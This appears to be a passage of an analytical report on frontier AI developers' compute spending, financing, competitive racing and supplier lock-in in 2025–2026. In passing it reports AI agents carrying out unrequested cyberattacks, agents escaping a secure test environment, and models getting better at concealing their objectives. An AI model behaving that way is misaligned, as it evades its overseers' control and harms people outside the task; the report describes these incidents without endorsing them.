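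The same method gives a rough idea of OpenAI's total capacity. Epoch AI puts the world's AI chips at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s and estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025, or the equivalent of 2 to 3 million H100s. Newer chips would need roughly 2 gigawatts to provide that much computing power. This estimate measures the compute OpenAI uses, which can differ greatly from what it owns, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains.

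### How much of the compute goes to training

OpenAI's best-documented year is 2024. Press reports put its spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research compute, with the last sum spread over several years. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. These estimates exclude the smaller experiments that OpenAI ran beforehand to find out what would work.

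The final training runs cost about $500 million, or 10% of the $5 billion that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all research and development compute that year. The $5 billion is more than the reported $3 billion and $1 billion combined, probably because OpenAI's accounts assign part of that year's research compute spending to later years.

| OpenAI's compute in 2024 | Estimated cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
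| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

When people quote the cost of training a model, they usually mean only the first row. Putting a developer's whole compute budget through the five steps would overstate the size of a training run, because only part of the budget goes to final runs. If OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2026 as it did in 2024, about $3.7 billion of its planned $50 billion would go to final runs. That would pay for about one and a half runs like the one in the example, before any supplier's profit.

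The 2024 shares may well be out of date, because OpenAI's compute spending has since grown about sevenfold and its paying customers have multiplied. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the journalist Ed Zitron made public, show total costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors reports that almost half of that went to Microsoft. This fits Epoch AI's estimate of roughly $17 billion of compute for the year, though the payments to Microsoft also include its revenue share. The total doesn't show how much of the computing was for research.

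Anthropic spent a somewhat smaller share of its compute budget on research in 2025. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of 60% to 40%. The inference figure comes from a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that serving customers cost Anthropic 60% of its $4.5 billion revenue.

Anthropic's prospectus lists compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Press accounts of how this spending divides between research and serving customers conflict with that total. Kahn's *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) gives $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for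 research computing and infrastructure, and the research figure alone exceeds the total in the filing.

The $9.7 billion is probably Anthropic's total research and development expense, including researchers' pay. Kahn also reports that Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. With $12.1 billion of computing and $16.3 billion of revenue, it would earn only $1.35. Using the filing's total gives $1.82, which is close to two dollars.

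If the $2.4 billion is right, at least $6.5 billion of the $8.945 billion, or 73%, went to something other than serving paying customers. Most of that was presumably research, though it could include free use of Claude. This broadly agrees with Downing's reading of the filing, that most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and development. The 73% is much less certain than the $8.945 billion total.

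Anthropic's cost of serving customers rose by 135% in a year, on Kahn's figures, while its revenue rose fourteenfold. Higher prices, more valuable uses and greater efficiency could each explain part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. If each chip can do more work every year, a developer can serve many more customers and still keep most of its chips for research.

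### OpenAI's spending projections

OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, which it presented as a more modest target than before. The forecast then rose to $665 billion, according to Parekh, and to $750 billion in July. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, reports that the increase was meant to give OpenAI's models an edge as developers competed hard for compute.

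In September the *Financial Times* reported a still higher figure, $856 billion, from a presentation OpenAI had prepared in July for a computing deal. This is 43% more than the February target. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that the two figures may cover different things, because the February one was for compute and the July one was for "computing power and infrastructure".

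The two July figures differ by $106 billion, most likely because they cover different spending. The larger one may include buildings or power equipment that OpenAI pays for itself. But the rise from $600 billion to $750 billion looks real, because both of those figures are for compute.

The gigawatt conversion can be used to test the plans. OpenAI told investors in April that it planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Parekh. If its capacity grew linearly from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 30 at the end of 2030, it would use an average of 16 gigawatts over five years, which would cost $680 billion at Epoch AI's rate. Adding suppliers' profits could bring the total to either July figure. The February target would have been a little low for 30 gigawatts, unless most of the capacity arrived late in the period.

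Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, estimated in November that OpenAI's disclosed agreements would lead to $614 billion of spending by 2030. 杨 (2026) explains in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* that the estimate assumes every known contract runs on schedule. Delays, cancellations or changes to hardware orders would reduce or postpone the spending.

Bernstein expects the yearly bill under these contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031. At Epoch AI's rate, that would pay for about 22 gigawatts. The $856 billion plan would require OpenAI to spend more sooner, an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, after the $50 billion for 2026.

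In November, between $136 billion and $242 billion of OpenAI's July plans had no known contract. Some of that money may be for contracts OpenAI hasn't announced or for sites it will build itself. OpenAI only intends to spend the rest, and can still drop those plans without paying anyone.

OpenAI's forecast of its losses fell while its planned spending rose. In May it expected to spend $305 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030, and by July it had cut this figure to $278 billion. Stan attributes this to partners, who pay for much of the construction. OpenAI still has to repay them through rent, some of which falls due after 2030, outside the forecast period. The July presentation also assumes that revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, so a shortfall in sales would increase the losses quickly.

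### Whether the money or the plan comes first

This table sets the main plans and totals beside revenue and the next fundraising.

| Date | Developer | Plan or total | Run-rate revenue | Next fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic | $50 billion of US infrastructure | Under $9 billion | $30 billion, three months later |
| December 2025 | Anthropic | $180 billion of rented servers through 2029 | About $9 billion | $30 billion, two months later |
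| February 2026 | OpenAI | About $600 billion by 2030 | $24 billion in March | $110 billion, a week later |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | $750 billion or $856 billion by 2030 | Over $40 billion | $11 billion, four months later |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Up to $517 billion of deals in eleven months | Over $65 billion | Listing, two months later |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $900.9 billion of obligations | $68 billion | Listing, nine days later |

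In every row, the plan comes before the next fundraising. This is weak evidence that plans cause funding rounds, because both companies now raise money so often that any plan will fall shortly after one round and shortly before another. Developers also have a reason to publish a plan just before they ask investors to pay for it.

Anthropic's $50 billion plan was almost four times as large as its biggest round until then and more than five times its annual revenue, so the company could not have funded it with money it already had. Lenders later supplied nearly $50 billion for the chips and buildings. Epoch AI points out that they assembled much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue, which will repay the debt, took off.

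Since then, Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases have grown nearly in proportion to its revenue. They were about 12 times its run-rate revenue at the end of 2025, which inter.capital puts at $9 billion, about 12 times in June 2026, and 13 times in November. Its cash went from modest to very large over the same months, so the money it had raised is a much poorer guide than revenue to how much compute it would order.

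The pattern suggests that Anthropic and its suppliers base the size of new contracts on revenue, perhaps partly because lenders and cloud companies do the same before they agree to build. But three dates can't prove that Anthropic follows a rule, and revenue also depends on compute, because more compute lets a developer sell more.

OpenAI's plans have also grown with its revenue, but more slowly. Its February target was 25 times its run-rate revenue in March, and the $750 billion plan was about 19 times its revenue in July. OpenAI made its largest promises when its revenue was small, and its revenue has since been catching up. Parekh contrasts the two companies in September, when Anthropic had higher revenue but fewer compute deals. Anthropic's later filings show larger signed obligations than OpenAI's, though they run to 2045 and OpenAI's plans stop at 2030.

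Fundraising seems to affect how a developer pays for its compute more than how much it orders. Having cash lets a developer sign compute contracts without a supplier's guarantee and survive a bad year, but a developer without cash can still sign if it finds partners willing to take the risk, as Anthropic did in 2025.

### Whether chips, power or finance is the tightest limit

Finance was not the tightest limit on Anthropic in 2026, when it had plenty of cash but computing capacity was scarce and expensive. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, found that at the end of June only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash. Yet in the next three months, about half of Anthropic's compute spending went on short-term contracts, whose high prices helped push it into an operating loss.

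Anthropic may have partly caused its own shortage. Dario Amodei has said that the company planned its purchases around a cautious growth forecast, so it was bound to need extra capacity if sales beat that forecast. But a customer who orders late pays a high premium only when suppliers have little spare capacity. Nolan reports that Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term capacity with its own leased data centres as they open.

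Finished capacity, meaning working chips in a building with power, was scarce. Whether chips or powered sites are scarcer is less clear. Sites may be scarcer because, as Epoch AI points out, land is of little use without a large grid connection, permits and a builder. Anthropic's partners used five sites in different places partly because each developer already controlled some of these. Anthropic also signs for buildings before it chooses chips, which is consistent with sites being scarcer.

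Delivery times also suggest that power and sites, more than chips, limit capacity that opens in 2027 or later. The lenders financing Anthropic's leased TPUs expect the racks to arrive over little more than a year, while some of OpenAI's new sites are unlikely to open before the second half of 2028. However, Anthropic has already ordered TPU capacity for as late as 2031, which it would have less reason to do if chips were easy to get. Power and sites still seem to be the tighter limit, but there is less evidence for this than for the overall shortage of finished capacity.

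Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic's record supports this, although Broadcom and Google backed most of the debt. But Epoch AI was writing in August, and the case is weaker for OpenAI. Its forecast loss of $278 billion over five years averages $56 billion a year, and it spent the autumn looking for buyers for $20 billion of shares. OpenAI can cover 2026 with the money from its spring round. After that it needs a successful listing, much higher revenue or more help from partners, and any of these could fail while suppliers still have capacity to rent. Finance already limits the smaller developers, which have raised a few billion dollars at most.

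Finance could also become the limit for Anthropic if its customers stop increasing their spending. At the end of June, according to Kahn, they had firm contracts to buy only about $10.8 billion of its services, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million. Williams calls the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances. More capacity will solve the problem if Anthropic ran out of compute to sell, but will make it worse if customers wanted less than the company expected.

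The price of short-term compute is the best early sign of a change. If it falls below the price of multi-year contracts, capacity is no longer scarce, and the developers with the largest long-term commitments will be paying more than their rivals. Bernstein expects trouble to appear first at specialist cloud companies, which borrow at high rates and depend on customers continuing to rent, while the largest cloud companies face little contract risk in the short term.

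## How to tell whether developers are racing each other

Two developers that order more chips every year may be racing, or they may have more customers. In the strict sense, developers race when their rivals' spending leads each of them to spend more than demand for its own products would justify. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, needs $5 billion of compute a year to serve its customers and improve its models at the pace they will pay for. If a rival called Cedar announces a large contract and Alder responds by raising its own order to $7 billion, the extra $2 billion counts as racing.

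Alder could place the same order for other reasons. Its customers may want more, or investors may be offering money so cheaply that extra chips look like a bargain. Chips may also be so scarce that Alder orders early because it fears getting none later. Scarcity is the hardest motive to separate from racing, because Cedar's order makes chips scarcer and Alder reacts to Cedar either way. Alder is racing if it orders because it fears falling behind Cedar's models, rather than because it fears turning customers away.

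### Three models of competition

In patent-race models, firms pay for research and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Glenn Loury, in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), assumed that each firm pays a lump sum at the start, and that a larger sum makes early success more likely. Each firm ignores the harm its spending does to its rivals' chances, so together they spend more than is best for society. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) also found that competition in research can lead firms to spend too much.

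Firms in Loury's model overspend, but they don't race in the strict sense. When rivals spend more, a firm's own chance of winning falls, so it spends less. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) reversed this result by assuming that firms pay for research as they go and stop when somebody wins, instead of committing a lump sum. Each firm then spends more when its rivals do. A ten-year take-or-pay contract is closer to Loury's lump sum, while salaries and short-term compute are closer to Lee and Wilde's running costs.

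A patent race has one winner, and the losers' research becomes worthless. Frontier AI hasn't worked that way so far, since OpenAI and Anthropic both have tens of billions of dollars of sales. The patent-race model would fit better if developers expected one decisive breakthrough, as Anthropic may. Mowshowitz reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

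John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) describes competition without a final prize. Firms choose how much to spend on improving their product, through research or advertising, and can't recover the money. Training a better model costs the same whether a million or a hundred million people use it, so a larger market justifies spending more on quality. In a simple version of Sutton's theory, each firm's fixed spending doubles when the market doubles. Anthropic's compute commitments fit this well, since they have grown roughly in step with its revenue.

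Sutton's firms still watch each other, because a firm that stops improving loses customers to one that keeps improving. Demand and rivalry therefore partly overlap, so an observer can't expect to separate them completely.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams give up safety to gain speed. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

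### A small worked case

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and all have chosen the same safety level *s*. If Alder lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*, so Alder gains *se*ε/µ. But Alder would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added ε of risk, so it loses ε/*n*. It stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1.

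With µ = 1, *e* = 1 and two teams, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 1 and adds two cases in which teams know more.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
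| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it can choose 0.3. If it chose 0.4, the second team could overtake it by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.1, and would prefer that small chance of success to losing.

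Nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies, so only the direction of these effects is informative. The model also leaves out money. A funding round that creates another serious competitor would usually raise the danger, though Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and when skill matters much more than cutting corners. Owning shares in a rival probably reduces enmity. Google owns over a tenth of Anthropic, which offsets some of its loss if Claude beats Gemini.

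### Three tests, applied to 2025 and 2026

An observer can check:

- whether rounds and contracts follow a rival's more closely than chance or market conditions would explain;
- what reasons executives and filings give for the spending;
- whether spending holds up when demand slows.

The timing looks suspicious at first. OpenAI priced three rounds between January 2025 and November 2026, each in a month when Anthropic had a round or its stock market listing. Anthropic had a round or its listing in five of those 23 months. If OpenAI had picked three months at random, the chance of all three matching would have been about 1 in 180.

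OpenAI announced its spring round only 15 days after Anthropic's Series G. Rounds this large take months to negotiate, so the two are more likely to share a cause than to be a move and a response. Both companies do best by selling shares when investors are keen on AI. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had filed draft listing papers, and Alphabet announced its $80 billion of share sales. SpaceX listed the same month.

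The listings suggest a different kind of race, for investors' money. SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had all filed to go public by June, according to Parekh. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* cited analysts who thought that going first could be decisive, because investors might not have the appetite for two big AI listings at once. Anthropic then sold every share it offered, while OpenAI postponed its listing and struggled to fill a much smaller private round. That fits the analysts' view, although OpenAI's losses could also explain its difficulties. Either way, capital wasn't cheap if it ran out after one listing, so cheap capital is a poor explanation for the events of autumn 2026.

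Cloud contracts also cluster in time. OpenAI added $100 billion to its Amazon contract in February 2026, and Anthropic promised Amazon more than $100 billion in April. Anthropic may have been responding to OpenAI, or Amazon may just as well have had a block of future capacity to sell and offered it to its two largest AI customers in turn.

Anthropic's main stated reason is that compute is scarce. Forlini quotes the company as telling investors that "the market for compute is intensely competitive". Anthropic also had demand from customers, with second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion against compute costs of $5.6 billion. OpenAI reportedly raised its 2030 spending plan to $750 billion to give its models an edge over rivals, a reason closer to racing.

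The most direct statement comes from senior employees at several leading developers, who in July 2026 acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The signatories know the companies from the inside, but they were also asking governments to support a global slowdown, which gave them a reason to stress the pressure. They were also describing the speed of development, which isn't quite the same as spending.

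The third test would be the most useful, but no leading developer has yet faced a real fall in demand. The closest case is Anthropic's third quarter, when growth slowed. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports that mention the slower growth alongside nearly a trillion dollars of compute commitments. Those commitments rose by 53% between the end of June and 10 November, which looks less reckless given that quarterly revenue still rose by 47%. Anthropic may also have negotiated many of the contracts before it saw the slowdown.

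Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on competition, since users disliked several Claude models and OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and also mentions claims that summer use is seasonally weak. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that about 80% of first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, which exposes Anthropic to falling prices. Buying more compute is rivalry if the aim is to win back customers who left for a better model, but it would be much harder to justify by demand if customers needed less AI.

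OpenAI's slow first half of 2026 gives a similar result. It raised its spending plan by a quarter between February and July, while its run-rate revenue grew by perhaps a fifth between March and the start of July. The gap is small, and OpenAI could drop a plan much more easily than a contract.

SpaceX rented chips to Anthropic and Google, which is some evidence against a strict race, since a company determined to build the best model first would have kept the chips for itself.

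| What happened | Racing | Customer demand | Cheap capital | Scarce chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic raised money in the same months | Possible | Possible | Best fit before autumn 2026 | Little bearing |
| Both made $100 billion deals with Amazon within about two months | Fits | Fits | Possible | Fits |
| Anthropic's commitments kept pace with its revenue | Weak fit | Best fit | Possible | Fits |
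| OpenAI raised its plan to gain an edge on rivals | Best fit | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| SpaceX rented chips to competitors | Counts against | Fits, since the renters had customers | Little bearing | Fits |

Most of these results fit Sutton's model, in which rivals keep spending more on quality because the market keeps growing. Racing in the strict sense may add to the spending, but the record doesn't show by how much. A clearer sign of racing would be a developer that kept increasing its orders for several quarters while its own sales fell and its rivals expanded.

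### What developers have said about slowing down together

In the precipice model, if one team becomes more careful on its own, a less careful rival is more likely to win. Teams can avoid this by agreeing to be careful together. Several developers have said they would slow down on roughly those terms.

On 4 June 2026, the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. It recommended keeping "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the report came in the same week as Anthropic's draft listing papers. Lawfare quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

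Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone.
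2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The plan doesn't involve halting training or promising to buy fewer chips, so Anthropic's growing compute commitments since then are not evidence that Amodei was insincere.

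Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed with the proposals the same day. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a race for market share and investors' cash is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it. The company in front usually has the least to lose from a slowdown. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't explain why competitors who were behind also agreed. They may share the worry, or they may have seen that agreeing in public would do them no harm.

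On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, making paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They date most of the coordination to 12 September but also cite the July employee statement as an early sign.

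A public reply welcoming a competitor's essay is much less definite than a contract with terms and dates. To win, the plaintiffs will probably need to show that the companies agreed on something more specific. Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work.

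The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for rules or an exemption. But the July signatories said competition discourages companies from slowing down alone, and President Trump had rejected calls for regulation. Even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers more cautious about safety talks, as the *Lawfare* article warned in March.

Anthropic's prospectus takes much the same position as Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz concludes that the company will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, but wants everything else to apply across the industry. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". Anthropic is therefore telling investors that it may give up some growth for safety, but it doesn't promise to do so if rivals won't.

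### What investor pressure does to safety work

There is little direct evidence on safety budgets and testing time, and the best of it is old. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control very capable AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received that much. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut some safety testing from months to days. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the shorter tests may not have been worse in every respect. Neither report shows that investors were the cause.

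Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with published goals that it grades itself, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's account. The company announced a $30 billion funding round the same month. The timing suggests a connection, but competition could have led Anthropic to drop the commitment even if it had needed no money.

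*The State of AI* cites Jacob Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later spoke publicly about his concerns. Coxon called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect when competitors are advancing. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a harsher argument, that fundraising and competition guide Anthropic's decisions more than its formal safeguards do. Coxon's account is more useful because he worked there, though it is one person's impression and he blames competitors more than investors.

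Safety testing may also need more time just to remain as effective as it is now. In *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at concealing their objectives. The company says its ability to measure their alignment, meaning how far they act as their developers intend, "may decline as a result". An unchanged safety budget could then provide less assurance each year.

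Money probably eases the pressure to race. A developer with plenty of cash can delay a release and still pay its staff and suppliers. If a safety delay cost Anthropic a fifth of its third-quarter revenue, it would lose $3.4 billion, about 1.5% of the cash it had after its listing. Kedrosky notes that Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest in the first half of 2026, more than its operating loss, although that income will disappear as it spends the cash.

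Investors have also tolerated Anthropic's expensive refusal to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models. Three months later, investors bought into Anthropic's Series H at more than twice the previous valuation. Even if shareholders had objected to the refusal, Anthropic's voting structure gives them little power to force a change of course.

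The main argument that funding adds to the pressure to race is that it comes with commitments. For the year starting in October 2026, Anthropic owes suppliers slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and it must pay them whether or not it releases a model on time. Some of Google's remaining investment depends on revenue targets, so a long delay for safety could reduce both sales and funding. Staff at a listed company, many of them paid in shares, also see every day how caution affects the share price.

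OpenAI has less room to pause than Anthropic because it loses more money and was still looking for investors in December. Even so, *Fortune* reported in late September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Competition and a shortage of cash evidently didn't prevent that pause, though stopping is easier to explain to investors after an embarrassing incident than before one.

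## How to judge who is locked in to whom

A company is locked in when leaving a partner would cost more than a better deal elsewhere would save. Suppose a developer called Alder rents chips from one cloud company, and a rival offers the same capacity for $800 million less over four years. Leaving would cost Alder $850 million: $600 million in minimum payments for capacity it no longer used, $150 million to adapt its software and $100 million in sales lost during the move. Alder therefore stays. Once only $300 million of minimum payments remains, leaving would cost $550 million, and the same offer would be worth taking.

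The same calculation is needed for the supplier. It may have built a data centre for Alder that it couldn't easily rent to anyone else. In that case, the threat of leaving gives Alder some bargaining power, even if Alder would rather stay.

### What makes leaving expensive

Take-or-pay minimums are the easiest cost to measure, because the contract states them in dollars. The amount still owed shrinks as the buyer pays, unless the two companies sign a larger contract first.

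Lock-in through software is harder to judge. Developers wrote most early AI software for Nvidia's chips, with Nvidia's programming tools. To move a model to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, engineers have to rewrite the routines that do the heaviest calculations, change how they divide the model among the chips, and check that it still gives the same results. Anthropic has already done much of this work. Forlini describes Anthropic's software for assigning work to different chips, which the company says took "years of significant investment to build". A developer with a few billion dollars may find it cheaper to stay with one supplier's chips and accept its prices.

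A developer that sells its models through only one cloud can't leave without asking its customers to move too. OpenAI was in that position with its API until Microsoft's exclusivity ended in April 2026. Anthropic has a milder problem, since about 40% of its third-quarter revenue came through cloud marketplaces. A bank that buys Claude through its Amazon account has its billing and security approvals there, so it may prefer another model on Amazon to Claude somewhere else.

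Debt can lock in both sides. Lenders who finance a data centre because a developer has leased it normally require the owner to get their consent before changing the lease. The owner and the developer might both prefer a shorter lease, but the lenders can refuse because they are counting on the rent. Debt of this kind finances much of Anthropic's leased capacity.

### What Anthropic can cancel

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276.2 billion, and must pay the difference if it spends less than the Google and Amazon minimums. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts $630 billion in seven service contracts and equipment leases from the October prospectus, 70% of it non-cancellable. A customer can usually leave a non-cancellable contract if the supplier fails to deliver, but not because it needs less computing. SpaceX's agreements, worth up to $120.5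 billion, probably make up most of the $189 billion that can be cancelled.

The November amendment added a different category of commitments, which depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals, or carry termination rights. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports $213.8 billion of these, of which only $4.3 billion falls due by September 2027. They are less binding than the cloud minimums, but some of the conditions also put Anthropic at risk. If a supplier can't finance a site, Anthropic doesn't get the capacity, though it avoids the rent.

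SpaceX's terms are the best documented because they appear in two companies' filings. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares them. Under the June version, either company could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. By October, the full monthly price was two and a half times as high, and the earliest notice dates had moved to January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. The capacity could therefore end as soon as early April 2027 under the first agreement and the end of May under the second.

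A notice period that both sides can use protects one side more than the other. Elon Musk wrote in May that "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's." SpaceX then told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, that it could easily redeploy Anthropic's capacity to other customers because frontier compute was scarce. SpaceX can use its right to end the contract to ask for a higher price while compute remains scarce, but Anthropic can use the same right to ask for a lower one if chips become plentiful.

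For now Anthropic looks like the more dependent side. SpaceX received about $5.03 billion in the third quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. This almost exactly matches the $5.0 billion of short-term compute that Rijo found in Anthropic's accounts, so SpaceX probably supplied nearly all of that compute. Short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the quarter but less than half of its computing power, because short-term capacity costs more. Cape Fear Advisors points out that SpaceX could withdraw before the long-term replacement capacity arrives.

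### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave total about $710 billion, but the public record doesn't show how much of that OpenAI could cancel. The minimums in the Oracle and Amazon contracts are secret. OpenAI's $250 billion order from Microsoft is firm but has no published schedule, which matters because a developer that can spread an order over fifteen years is much less constrained than one that has to use it in five. By contrast, OpenAI's firm commitment to AMD is public, and it covers only the first of six gigawatts.

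Suppliers' filings fill few of these gaps. SpaceX has not named Anthropic in any filing since its June prospectus, even though the price and exit dates of their deal changed a great deal. OpenAI will have to describe its most important contracts when it publishes its own prospectus. Until then, it is a guess to assume either that OpenAI must pay the full $710 billion or that it can drop most of it.

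### Suppliers that depend on one customer

Oracle had $638 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of its last financial year. If OpenAI's contract is worth the reported $300 billion, it made up about 47% of that total, and about 45% once the total had risen to $664 billion at the end of August. The contract would average $60 billion a year over five years, compared with Oracle's entire revenue last year of $67.4 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

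Oracle is spending ahead of that revenue. 鲍 and 张 report free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion and capital spending of $55.7 billion for one quarter, but these look like full-year totals, since Oracle expects to spend about $70 billion in all of the following year. About $75 billion of the $638 billion comes from arrangements in which customers pay in advance or supply their own chips, which reduces Oracle's risk a little.

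CoreWeave depends on OpenAI much less. OpenAI's contracts are worth at most $22.4 billion, or 22% of CoreWeave's backlog of about $104 billion, and OpenAI has probably used up part of them already. Meta also has a contract with CoreWeave, worth about four times CoreWeave's last annual revenue. But CoreWeave has less money to fall back on than Oracle. Its free cash flow was minus $5.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and it relies on debt, customers' prepayments and share sales to keep building. A late payment that Oracle could absorb might cause CoreWeave trouble with its lenders.

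Smaller suppliers can be far more exposed. Nscale, which is building capacity for Anthropic, had revenue of $33 million in 2025 and $103.4 billion of contracts at the end of August 2026. Anthropic and Microsoft accounted for 85% of those contracts, and only $2.6 billion was active. TeraWulf's 20-year lease with Anthropic is worth about 113 times its latest annual revenue. Either company would be in serious difficulty without Anthropic. But Anthropic also needs both companies to raise enough money to finish building, and Nscale had still not priced its share sale in October.

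Although SpaceX also has rocket and satellite businesses, it received 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue from a customer that appears to be Anthropic, up from 19.5% the quarter before. In June, SpaceX told the regulator that it did not substantially depend on the agreements. That claim is less convincing now that the share has risen.

A supplier's exposure is the difference between the rent in the contract and what another customer would pay. Suppose OpenAI stopped paying Oracle $60 billion a year and Oracle could rent the same capacity to others for $45 billion. Oracle would lose $15 billion a year, not $60 billion. If the market price had fallen to half the contract rent, it would lose $30 billion. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said around September that supply met only about 70% of demand. A supplier with finished capacity could therefore probably find a new tenant quickly today, but one with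 a half-built site and a large loan would find it harder.

### Customers that can leave at short notice

Anthropic's customers are much less locked in than Anthropic is, since many can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June 2026, customers had firm contracts with Anthropic for about $10.8 billion, while Anthropic had $587 billion of purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started, about 54 times as much.

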